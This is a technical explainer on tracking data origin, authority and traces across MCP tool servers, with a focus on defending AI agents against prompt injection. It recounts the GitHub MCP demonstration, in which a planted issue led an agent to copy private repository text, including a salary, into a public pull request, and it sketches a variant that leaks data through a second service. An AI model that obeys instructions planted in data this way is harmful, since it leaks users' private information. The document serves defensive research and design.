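# Shared Standards for Taint Labels, Authentication and Tracing in AI Agent Tools

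## What gets lost when an agent combines tools from different providers?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that searches a mailbox, reads a file or opens a support ticket. A company that builds the application and all its tools can keep whatever records it likes of where each piece of data came from, who asked for it and what happened next. But many agents use tools from several companies, connected by the user, and one company's records are of little use to another unless both have agreed on a format.

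Three kinds of information tend to get lost when an agent combines tools from different companies: where data came from and how far it may go, who is making a call and on whose authority, and which steps led to an action. Engineers track these with taint labels, authentication and authorization, and tracing, respectively. Much of the work to standardize all three takes place in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released its latest revision on 28 July 2026, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads measure use only loosely, but this many show that MCP is not a niche format.

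### How an agent calls a tool

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or at a company across the internet. A client is the part of the host that communicates with a server using the protocol, and the host creates a separate client for each server.

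The Model Context Protocol project describes an architecture designed to keep servers separate. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host controls whatever passes between them. This protects users from snooping by servers, but it also means that no server's operator can notice when text from one server is being sent out through another.

At the start of a task, the client sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and, optionally, annotations in which the server's author describes how the tool behaves. The host gives these definitions to the model along with the user's request. When the model picks a tool and writes the arguments, the client sends them to the server as a `tools/call` request. The example below uses an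 illustrative tool name and arguments to request the open issues (bug reports and suggestions) in a public repository from a code-hosting server.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_issues",
    "arguments": { "owner": "alice", "repo": "public-repo" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0" },
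      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the function and returns a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Issue 1: The ghosts get stuck in corners. Issue 2: ..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The host adds the text of a tool's result to what the model reads next, and the model either picks another tool or finishes. In the tool specification of the Model Context Protocol, a result can also carry annotations for audience, priority and time of last modification. The audience annotation marks whether content is meant for the user or for the model, but does not record who is allowed to read it.

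In the Model Context Protocol, clients and servers put data about a message in its `_meta` field. The base specification requires every request to carry the protocol version and the client's capabilities there, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The field should normally include the client's name and version too, but the client reports these itself and nobody checks them, so the specification warns implementers against relying on them for security decisions. Three other keys are reserved for trace context, the identifiers that let several systems join their records of one request. Anyone may add more keys under their own prefix, such as `com.example/`. No reserved key records where the data in a message came from or how confidential it is.

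Since the July revision, each request must also be self-contained. Previously, client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier for the client to include in later requests. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained when it posted the release candidate, that identifier tied the client to the copy of the server that issued it. Operators running many copies behind a load balancer found this a nuisance. The revision removed both the handshake and the session. Servers can no longer infer anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection. If a shop's server needs to keep track of a basket, it returns a basket number, and the model passes that number back as an ordinary argument. The project's list of changes since July contains only minor items, so this design is still current.

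Any taint, authentication or tracing information that a server's operator should have about the history of a call must therefore travel inside that call. The old sessions would not have helped much anyway, since each covered only one client and one server and left out what the agent had done elsewhere.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The history of a piece of text matters because a model may follow instructions in it. Prompt injection is text planted in data that an agent reads to make the model do this. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text. But the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a stranger's email all reach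 the model as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which of them it should take instructions from. The user is the victim of prompt injection, which Willison distinguishes from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to say something its maker doesn't want it to say.

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the set of three conditions that let prompt injection lead to data theft: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. The outside channel may not be obvious. For example, a tool that loads an image from a web address can leak stolen text in the address.

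Willison listed fourteen earlier products with this kind of vulnerability, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. That fix requires a single vendor to control the route, but MCP encourages users to assemble the trifecta themselves from different vendors' tools, so no one vendor can block that route. Willison also scorns products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

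### A leak through a code-hosting server

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, published what has become a standard demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited* by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work on them. The researchers set up a user with several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue on a public repository, so they filed one there. In the issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained that the project's author deserved wider recognition and asked the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and write about the author.

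The user then asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change, which anyone can read on a public repository). The pull request exposed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

The attack involved no break-in, the tools were genuine, and the researchers place the fault outside the server's code. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, the server gave the agent access to the private repositories because the agent was working on the user's own account. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project concedes that the protocol itself cannot enforce its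 security principles, so MCP can only recommend human confirmation.

This was one staged run with a model from May 2025, and Invariant Labs gave no success rate. It shows that the path exists, but not how often a current model would take it.

Suppose the same user has also connected a document service, run by a different company, with a tool that publishes text as a web page. The planted issue could contain instructions to publish a page instead of opening a pull request. Even if the page were never made public, the second company would receive the private text, because the text is an argument of the tool call. The Model Context Protocol project's review of tool annotations describes a similar chain that researchers built from a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The review concludes that risk is a property of the whole session, meaning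 everything the agent has connected to and read so far, rather than of any single server.

The obvious fix also fails once the second company is involved. Invariant Labs published a rule for its own guardrail product that stops an agent from accessing two different repositories in one session. The rule compares the repository names in pairs of repository calls, and it would have caught the original attack. A call to the document service has no repository name to compare, so the rule as published would let it through. A security team could extend the rule to the document service and to each further service the user connects, but a shared label is supposed to save them that work.

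| Call | Server | Credential | What shaped the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the public issues | Code host | User's, valid | The user's request |
| Read the private repository | Code host | User's, valid | The planted issue |
| Open a public pull request | Code host | User's, valid | The planted issue and the private text |
| Publish a page (the other exit) | Document service | User's, valid | The planted issue and the private text |

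Standard MCP messages have a place for everything in this table except the last column. The request that opens the pull request has the same form as the harmless one printed earlier, with a different tool name and arguments.

### Three separate questions

Whether the private text may go into a public pull request depends on two facts. The text came from a repository that outsiders may not read, and a stranger's words influenced the decision to send it. Either fact makes the data tainted, meaning that a confidential or untrusted source lies behind it, and a label is a machine-readable mark that records this. The code host's operator has both facts when the server returns its results, since GitHub's own settings determine which repositories are private and who can file issues. The facts are lost once the results enter the model's context. The model then writes new text, perhaps a paraphrase,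 and searching it for copied strings will not reliably show its origin. Taint tracking deals with how a host can carry labels past that point.

The call also cannot be judged by its content alone, because the same pull request would have been proper if the owner had decided to publish the private project.

To show who is calling and with what authority, the client presents an access token, a credential issued by an authorization server, usually through OAuth. In the example, the token is genuine and its owner may read the private repository and write to the public one, so the code host is right to accept both calls. A token covering only the public repository would have stopped the private read, and Invariant Labs recommends limiting access in this way. But it also notes that such fixed permissions restrict what the agent can do, and a user who needs the agent in both repositories will grant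 access to both. With the document service, two companies each check their own token correctly, and the data still leaks. A valid token also doesn't show whether the user or the planted issue prompted the call.

Tracing helps explain what led to an action. A trace is the record of one request across several systems, made up of spans that each record a single step. Invariant Labs published the agent's complete trace of the leak, which shows the issue, the private read and the pull request in order, but by then the salary was public. The trace establishes the sequence of events, and a reader has to infer that the issue caused the pull request. If the data leaves through the document service, combining both companies' records into one trace also requires the second company to keep the identifiers it received and be willing to share its records.

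Labels alone also leave gaps. If someone steals the user's token and closes every issue in the public repository, authentication has failed, but confidentiality labels give no reason to stop the calls because no confidential data moves. And if a host blocks the pull request because of a label, finding the source of the taint without a trace may require a tedious search through forty earlier results.

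### Who writes the conventions

Several organizations write the shared standards. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and the protocol is now under the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The MCP project decides on changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Google started the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines how software records traces and names their fields. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines the format of the identifiers that join those traces, and MCP's three reserved trace keys follow that format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth. MCP's July revision adopts one of OAuth's later security fixes, a check that an authorization response comes from the server the client expected. The National Institute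 of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, mostly publishes guidance on security and identity and leaves message formats to the others.

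## How does taint tracking work inside a single agent?

A host that tracks taint puts a label on every piece of data its agent handles, computes a new label whenever the agent combines data, and checks the labels before any tool call that could do harm. Security researchers call the general method information-flow control and applied it to ordinary programs long before agents existed. The rules for combining labels work almost unchanged in agents, but the model's output is harder to label because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped it.

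### Label arithmetic

A label is a pair of values. Confidentiality records who may read the data, and integrity records how much trust it deserves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual minimal version, with two values for each: public or private, and trusted or untrusted. Private ranks above public, and trusted ranks above untrusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data with labels (c₁, i₁) and (c₂, i₂), the result takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity:

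```
combined label = ( max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂) )
```

A summary of a private, trusted report and a public, untrusted web page is therefore private and untrusted.

Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for most companies. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) also uses a set of permitted readers as the confidentiality half of the label. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. Neither original set is stricter than the other, so the combined text needs a new label instead of the higher of the two. The labels only need to form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

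A sink is a tool that may do harm or send data out. Each sink has a policy, which *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) defines as the highest confidentiality C the tool may receive and the lowest integrity I it may accept. Data labeled (c, i) may enter the tool only if c ≤ C and i ≥ I. Ordinary code checks this before the call leaves the host, so the wording of an email or issue cannot change the result.

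### The planted issue, step by step

In the code-hosting attack, an agent read a stranger's issue in a public repository, fetched text from the owner's private repositories and put it into a public pull request. A host that tracked labels would have recorded the following.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about the open issues | Public, trusted | Public, trusted | None needed |
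| The agent lists the public issues | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted | Passes |
| The agent reads a private repository | Private, trusted | Private, untrusted | Passes |
| The agent tries to open a public pull request | Private, untrusted | Unchanged | Blocked |

The issues are untrusted because anyone can file one. The private repository is trusted, assuming that only the owner can write to it, but its text joins a context that already contains the planted issue. The pull request fails on both counts because it would show private text to everyone and a stranger's words may have prompted it. A call to publish the text through another company's document service would fail for the same reasons. Invariant Labs' rule had no repository name to compare in that call, but a label check depends only on whether the tool sends text to people outside the permitted readers.

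A stricter policy could have stopped the agent from reading the private data. In their tests, Costa and colleagues require a trusted context for a few tools that only fetch data, such as one that returns the user's personal details.

They combine the two checks in three ways, depending on the tool. Payments and deletions need a trusted context. Adding people to a calendar event needs both a trusted context and permitted readers. Emails and chat messages need only one of the two. If this last, permissive policy applied to the code host's pull requests, an agent that had read only public issues could quote them in a pull request. The agent could also publish a private README at the owner's request, as long as it had read nothing untrusted, because the policy treats a request made in a trusted context as intended. The attack would still fail, so the policy would distinguish the leak from an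 identical pull request that the owner wanted. It would not prevent honest mistakes, however. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misunderstand the user and cause similar damage even when it has read only trusted data.

### Why one untrusted read taints everything

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. But a language model reads its whole context as one sequence, and any token in it may influence any word of the output. The planted issue can make the model choose a different tool even if none of the issue's words appear in the arguments. The cautious approach is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

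A context's label can only get stricter, so one untrusted read early in a session leaves the context untrusted for the rest of it. After listing the public issues, the agent in the example could no longer do anything that requires a trusted context, including the harmless tasks the user wanted done.

Costa and colleagues measured the loss in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the chat service Slack. They applied the cautious tracking rule and their policies to a plain agent running OpenAI's o1, without any attacks. Its completion rate fell from 96.2% to 37.5% in banking and from 87.6% to 17.1% in Slack. The rate fell much less in travel, because many travel tasks use only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context.

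### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The main remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the tools. Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, does this by using two models. A planner calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools. CaMeL and FIDES, two of the best-known research systems, implement this pattern.

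In FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the host compares the label of each field in a tool's result with the label of the context. If adding a field would make the context's label stricter, the host stores the field in its memory and gives the planner only a variable name. For the list of issues, the planner might receive the issue numbers and dates, which the code host sets, and a placeholder such as `#list_issues-0.body#` instead of the text. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool as an argument, and the host fills in the real content when it makes the call.

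If a task requires reading the text, the planner sends the placeholder and a question to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the text's label. A user can get a summary of the open issues this way. The planted issue may still spoil the summary, or even cause the quarantined model to return an empty one. But the planner never receives the request to go through the private repositories, and the quarantined model has no tool for opening them.

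This stops working when the next step depends on the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check the latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. To find out whether one does, the planner can open the variable and taint its context, or it can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no. Costa and colleagues add the data type to the label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted prose, because one bit can hardly carry an instruction. However, a planner that asks forty such questions takes in up to forty bits, and the combination rule still gives the answers together the label of a single yes or no. The benchmark doesn't measure how much this matters, because Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of those runs.

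The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed with o1 and no attack, as Costa and colleagues report it.

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Policy checks cut the plain agent's average score across the four settings from 84% to 44%, and FIDES raised it to 61%. FIDES gained 16 percentage points over the plain agent with checks when using o1, but only 8 with the weaker GPT-4o, which often confused variable names. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably handle the variables better.

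Better models will not recover all the lost tasks, though. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies block on purpose. To the host, a bill with payment instructions looks just like a prompt injection, because the two differ only in what the user intended. In banking and in Slack, over 40% of the tasks have a next step that depends on what a tool returns.

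The security tests used GPT-4o and an attack whose planted text names the tools the agent should call. The attack succeeded 152 times against the plain agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. It succeeded 20 times against a simple defense in which a model picks the necessary tools at the start and drops the rest. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scorer counted three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected the runs by hand and reduced the count to zero. One reason they give for such discrepancies is that the scorer sometimes counts a call that the policy has blocked.

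The choice of labels limits what this zero means. A field counted as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This is a clean test of enforcement, but it doesn't show whether someone who had never seen the attacks would have labeled the same fields. FIDES was also not optimized for speed. Each question to the quarantined model adds a turn, which adds delay and uses tokens.

### Planning before any tool runs

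*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which separates the two models more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the planner translates the user's request into a program and never sees the values that the program produces. The quarantined model interprets tool outputs but cannot alter the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking these records. A policy can require, for example, that an argument come from one particular trusted source, which a two-value label can't express. The drawback is that the protection depends on how well each policy is written.

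Girrens and Wang designed SPA so that a program can check the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner runs once per request and writes its plan in a small language with six kinds of steps. The program then works out the label of every value in the plan and compares it with the policy of every tool. If a step fails, the request ends, because repeated attempts would let the planner adjust an unsafe plan until it passed. If a branch of the plan depends on an untrusted value, the program treats every step inside the branch as untrusted, even if the value never appears there.

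A fixed plan is not enough on its own. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the plan matches the request, but an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. SPA blocks untrusted arguments to tools that require trusted ones. The payment policy in the FIDES benchmark runs would have allowed this payment, because it checked only whether the agent decided to pay in a trusted context, not the labels of the arguments. FIDES can enforce the stricter rule, though, and Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient for messages.

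Checking every argument cuts the number of completed tasks by nearly half. On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, SPA without label checks completed 53.0% of the tasks and let through four of 949 attacks. With label checks it stopped all 949, but it completed only 29.0% of the tasks, and the checker rejected about half of all plans. The four additional attacks stopped are a poor measure of the checks' benefit, because the attack in these tests plants instructions, which a fixed plan mostly ignores anyway. The label checks are meant for cases like the false account number, which these tests hardly cover. A fair judgment of the trade-off would need a benchmark with many attacks of that kind.

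SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. It stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. On a version of AgentDojo that splits each task into several requests, label checks lowered the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the attack success rate was 0.2%. In two of the runs counted as successful attacks, the checker had rejected the plan.

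Tool descriptions are a weak point for anyone who connects servers from several companies. FIDES treats the descriptions as trusted, but in MCP each server supplies its own, and they go into the planner's input. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner never receives the real descriptions. Instead, a model invents the tools that the request seems to need, the planner uses these invented tools, and a later step matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of the runs. In this mode, the agent completed 14.1% of the tasks without label checks and 6.7% with them, which is too few for practical use.

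### Estimating what influenced a call

A tracker could also try to find which parts of the context mattered to the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that looks for a subset of the context that is enough to produce a similar answer, generates the answer again from that subset, and labels the new answer based on the subset. FIDES could use this method but leaves it out for simplicity.

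*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. For each call to a sink, it searches the arguments for traces of untrusted text, first exact matches, then passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant, and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the text influenced the call. In the code-hosting attack, it would replace the planted issue with a neutral one and ask whether the agent would still have opened the pull request.

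Unlike cautious tracking, NeuroTaint can avoid flagging the many harmless calls that follow an untrusted read. Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow from source to sink. On this benchmark, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, which means it missed about 13 flows and raised about 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question about influence used 457 tokens.

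The comparison with FIDES is somewhat questionable. Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a tool that looks for known paths from sources to sinks, and say it misses a poisoned search result that redirects the agent to a different tool. In the design Costa and colleagues describe, a planner that had read the search result would pass the result's untrusted label on to the next call, and the policy could block that call whatever its arguments were. The low score shows that FIDES is poor at identifying which flows really happened, but it doesn't need to identify them to block calls that might be unsafe, which is what it was built to do.

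### Guarantees and detection rates

The zeros for FIDES and SPA rest on a fixed rule, so rewording an attack doesn't help if the labels and policies are right and every call passes through the check. Costa and colleagues define the guarantee as explicit secrecy, which means that private data cannot flow directly into a place that outsiders can observe. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, their order, or their timing. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the user reads. For example, FIDES lets through an AgentDojo injection that makes the agent praise a travel destination, though the text keeps its untrusted label and the host could show that label to the user.

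NeuroTaint's scores are detection rates on a particular set of scenarios, and an attacker who studies the detector may succeed more often than those rates suggest. The same is true of any system in which a model assigns the labels. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) has a model mark the risks in a request to a group of cooperating agents, then applies fixed rules to the marks. This cut attack success from 69.3% to 12.7% on average over four benchmarks, but rewriting the requests with known jailbreak techniques raised it again, to as much as 32.3%. SafeFlow's rules are deterministic, like those of FIDES, but they can't make up for a label that the model got wrong.

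### Exceptions and the size of a label

Since combining data only makes labels stricter, people need a way to deliberately relax them. Declassification lowers the confidentiality of data, for example when the owner decides to publish a private README. Endorsement raises its integrity, for example when a maintainer reads a stranger's issue and approves it for the agent to act on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls authorizing such exceptions securely a longstanding challenge. The model shouldn't grant them itself, because planted text might cause it to do so.

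People can grant them, but they tend to click "Always Allow" after a while. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could endorse a document after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature on technical documentation could justify a narrower taint label. But the signature only proves who wrote the document, which may still be wrong or dangerous, so a policy has to state explicitly what the signature permits.

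Many exceptions would be unnecessary if labels covered smaller pieces of data. In a program, a tracker can label single variables or whole files, but a model's context is a stream of tokens with no natural boundaries for labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists practical choices such as one label per message or per source website. FIDES accepts a label on any field of a structured result, and the label covers everything inside that field.

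One banking task shows both a benefit and a drawback of labelling fields separately. The user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Amounts and dates were trusted, while the descriptions, which other people can write, stayed hidden in variables. The agent judged one large amount suspicious and changed the password without looking at any description. A single label on the whole list would have led the policy to block the change. The benchmark counted the task as done, although the agent had skipped part of the work. Girrens and Wang expect labels on single fields and separate requirements for each argument to recover some of the tasks SPA lost, but someone would then have to make a decision for every field and every argument.

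### Labels and policies written by hand

Each of these systems needs a correct label on what every tool returns and a policy for what every tool accepts, and people wrote all of these in advance. None of the systems can determine from the text alone that a repository is private or that strangers can file issues in it.

Costa and colleagues wrapped AgentDojo's tools in functions that add labels, and assigned one of their three policies to each of 27 tools. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. For SPA, whoever deploys the agent defines the confidentiality and integrity scales, the limits on each tool's inputs and a minimum label for its outputs. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that a mistake in these settings can block safe work or let an attack through. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and NeuroTaint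 reads its sources and sinks from a configuration file, with defaults for common tools. In SafeFlow, a model applies the labels, but people choose the seven available labels and write the blocking rules.

Writing labels and policies for every tool is manageable for a benchmark, where the tools are known and never change. But an MCP user can connect a server unknown to the host's developers, who will have written no labels or policies for its tools. The server's operator often knows who can read and write the data, but the host can use that knowledge only if the server sends it in a form the host can process.

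## What would a shared taint label look like in a tool protocol?

A shared taint label would be a few standard fields in a tool's result that the server fills in for the host, showing how confidential the data is and whether a stranger could have written it. MCP has no such fields, only four hints that describe tools, and contributors have filed a series of drafts to extend those hints. The closest to a taint label is SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It puts labels on both results and requests.

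### The four hints MCP has now

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool definition.

| Hint | Meaning of `true` | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | `false` |
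| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | `true` |

By default, a client that follows the specification assumes that a tool without hints may delete things and contact outsiders. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to interrupt the user. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that VS Code Copilot asks for confirmation before using any tool not marked read-only, and that Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel.

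All four hints describe the tool, so they stay the same whatever a call returns. A code host's file-reading tool is read-only for both public and private repositories, and the client can't tell from the hints which kind it has just read. No hint marks private data, and *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) points out that even a tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world may read passwords from local files. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) describes a similar gap he found while connecting an agent to Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. MCP gives a host no information about how sensitive the data it exchanges with a given server may be.

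`openWorldHint` is the nearest thing to a taint label, but Dumbris notes that it does not distinguish reading untrusted input from sending data out. A host has to tell these apart to stop leaks.

### Labels on results and requests

In SEP-1913, labels describe the data. The server attaches them to a result, and the client attaches them to later requests. A companion proposal, *SEP-1862* (Morrow, writing as SamMorrowDrums, 2025), lists five fields for a result. *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, by the developer gyorgy, gives the three levels of `sensitiveHint`, and Dumbris describes how the fields combine.

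| Field | Value | What it records | Combining two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Low, medium or high | How sensitive the data is | Keep the higher level |
| `privateHint` | Yes or no | Whether the data is private | Yes if either is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Yes or no | Whether the data came from outside | Yes if either is yes |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Yes or no | Presumably, whether the server noticed signs of an attack | Yes if either is yes |
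| `attribution` | A list of sources | Where the data came from | Merge the lists |

The first two fields record confidentiality and the next two record integrity, so these are the same rules for combining labels that a single agent's host already uses. Sensitivity never falls during a session, and a "yes" never turns back into a "no". The `attribution` field doesn't block anything by itself, but when the host refuses a call, it can use the field to show the user which source caused the refusal.

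Combining by union works only because "yes" is the risky answer in all these fields. Another draft, SEP-1487, proposes a `trustedHint`, where "yes" is presumably the safe answer. If a host combined that hint by union, one trusted file would make a stranger's issue trusted too. A standard therefore has to specify each field's combining rule as well as its name.

Labels on requests would give a server's operator information that MCP doesn't now provide. If an agent tried to publish a page through a document service, a label could show that private data had influenced the request, and the service could refuse to make the page public. But an `attribution` list that names a private repository would also reveal the repository's existence to the document service. MCP's architecture is supposed to keep servers from getting information about each other, so a client would have to shorten or remove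 such lists before sending them to another company.

SEP-1913 grew out of an earlier proposal on trust annotations, SEP-711. Morrow summarized it with the same features in November 2025 and January 2026, including separate labels for the items in a mixed result. The proposal later came to the Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Reichel, which can recommend changes but not adopt them. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed SEP-1913 as a draft and left open whether tool responses should have annotations.

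Its charter also lets members try out code in an experimental repository, although building reference implementations isn't the group's main purpose. The repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), dates from 17 March 2026 and held only 37 kilobytes in June.

On 28 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's index of accepted and final proposals still contained none of the annotation drafts discussed here. Their next chance of inclusion is the release planned for 30 March 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires proposals to be final and merged two and a half months before the release, by mid-January.

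### The planted issue with labels

In the code-hosting attack, a stranger's issue led an agent to copy private text into a public pull request. The messages below replay it with SEP-1913's field names. The values are illustrative, as is their position under a `com.example/` key in `_meta`. The agent first asks for the public issues, and the code host returns them with a label:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
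  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Issue 1: The ghosts get stuck in corners. Issue 2: ..." }
    ],
    "_meta": {
      "com.example/trust": {
        "sensitiveHint": "low",
        "privateHint": false,
        "openWorldHint": true,
        "maliciousActivityHint": false,
        "attribution": ["code-host/alice/public-repo/issues"]
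      }
    }
  }
}
```

Anyone can file an issue, so `openWorldHint` is true. The planted issue contains only a request to write about the project's author, so a scanner for malicious text might well miss it. The label still works because it depends on who can write to the issue list, not on what the issue contains.

The agent follows the planted request and reads a private repository:

```json
{
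  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Plans: move to South America. Salary: ..." }
    ],
    "_meta": {
      "com.example/trust": {
        "sensitiveHint": "medium",
        "privateHint": true,
        "openWorldHint": false,
        "maliciousActivityHint": false,
        "attribution": ["code-host/alice/private-repo"]
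      }
    }
  }
}
```

The code host knows that the repository is private, but it has probably not examined the text, so it rates the salary as medium like everything else in there. The host application now combines the two labels. Its context has medium sensitivity, contains private data and contains outside text. The model then writes a pull request, and the client prepares this message:

```json
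{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": {
      "owner": "alice",
      "repo": "public-repo",
      "title": "Add a section about the author",
      "body": "Alice is planning to move to South America ..."
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
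      "com.example/trust": {
        "sensitiveHint": "medium",
        "privateHint": true,
        "openWorldHint": true,
        "maliciousActivityHint": false,
        "attribution": [
          "code-host/alice/public-repo/issues",
          "code-host/alice/private-repo"
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

**The client stops here, before it sends the third message.** SEP-1913 would make it possible to enforce a policy that gyorgy gives as an example, keeping private data out of tools marked open-world. The pull-request tool is marked open-world, and the context contains private data. The same rule would cover another company's tool for publishing web pages.

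If the code host's server didn't send labels, the client could still apply a default, but it couldn't distinguish the public file from the private one. The client also has to support the label fields. The Model Context Protocol project's review of annotations recommends trying out new fields under `_meta` before proposing them, but warns that off-the-shelf clients won't read keys they aren't built to recognize. Such a client would pass the messages above through unchecked, so the leak would still happen.

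### Which tools can send data out, and to whom?

The policy in the example blocks too much. Once the agent has read the private repository, it can't list the public issues again, because the listing tool is also open-world, even though it reads strangers' text and publishes nothing. Dumbris describes an `egressHint`, suggested in a March 2026 discussion, which would mark tools that can send data outside the system. The pull-request tool would have it and the listing tool wouldn't. Whoever labels a web search tool would have to remember that a search query can carry stolen text.

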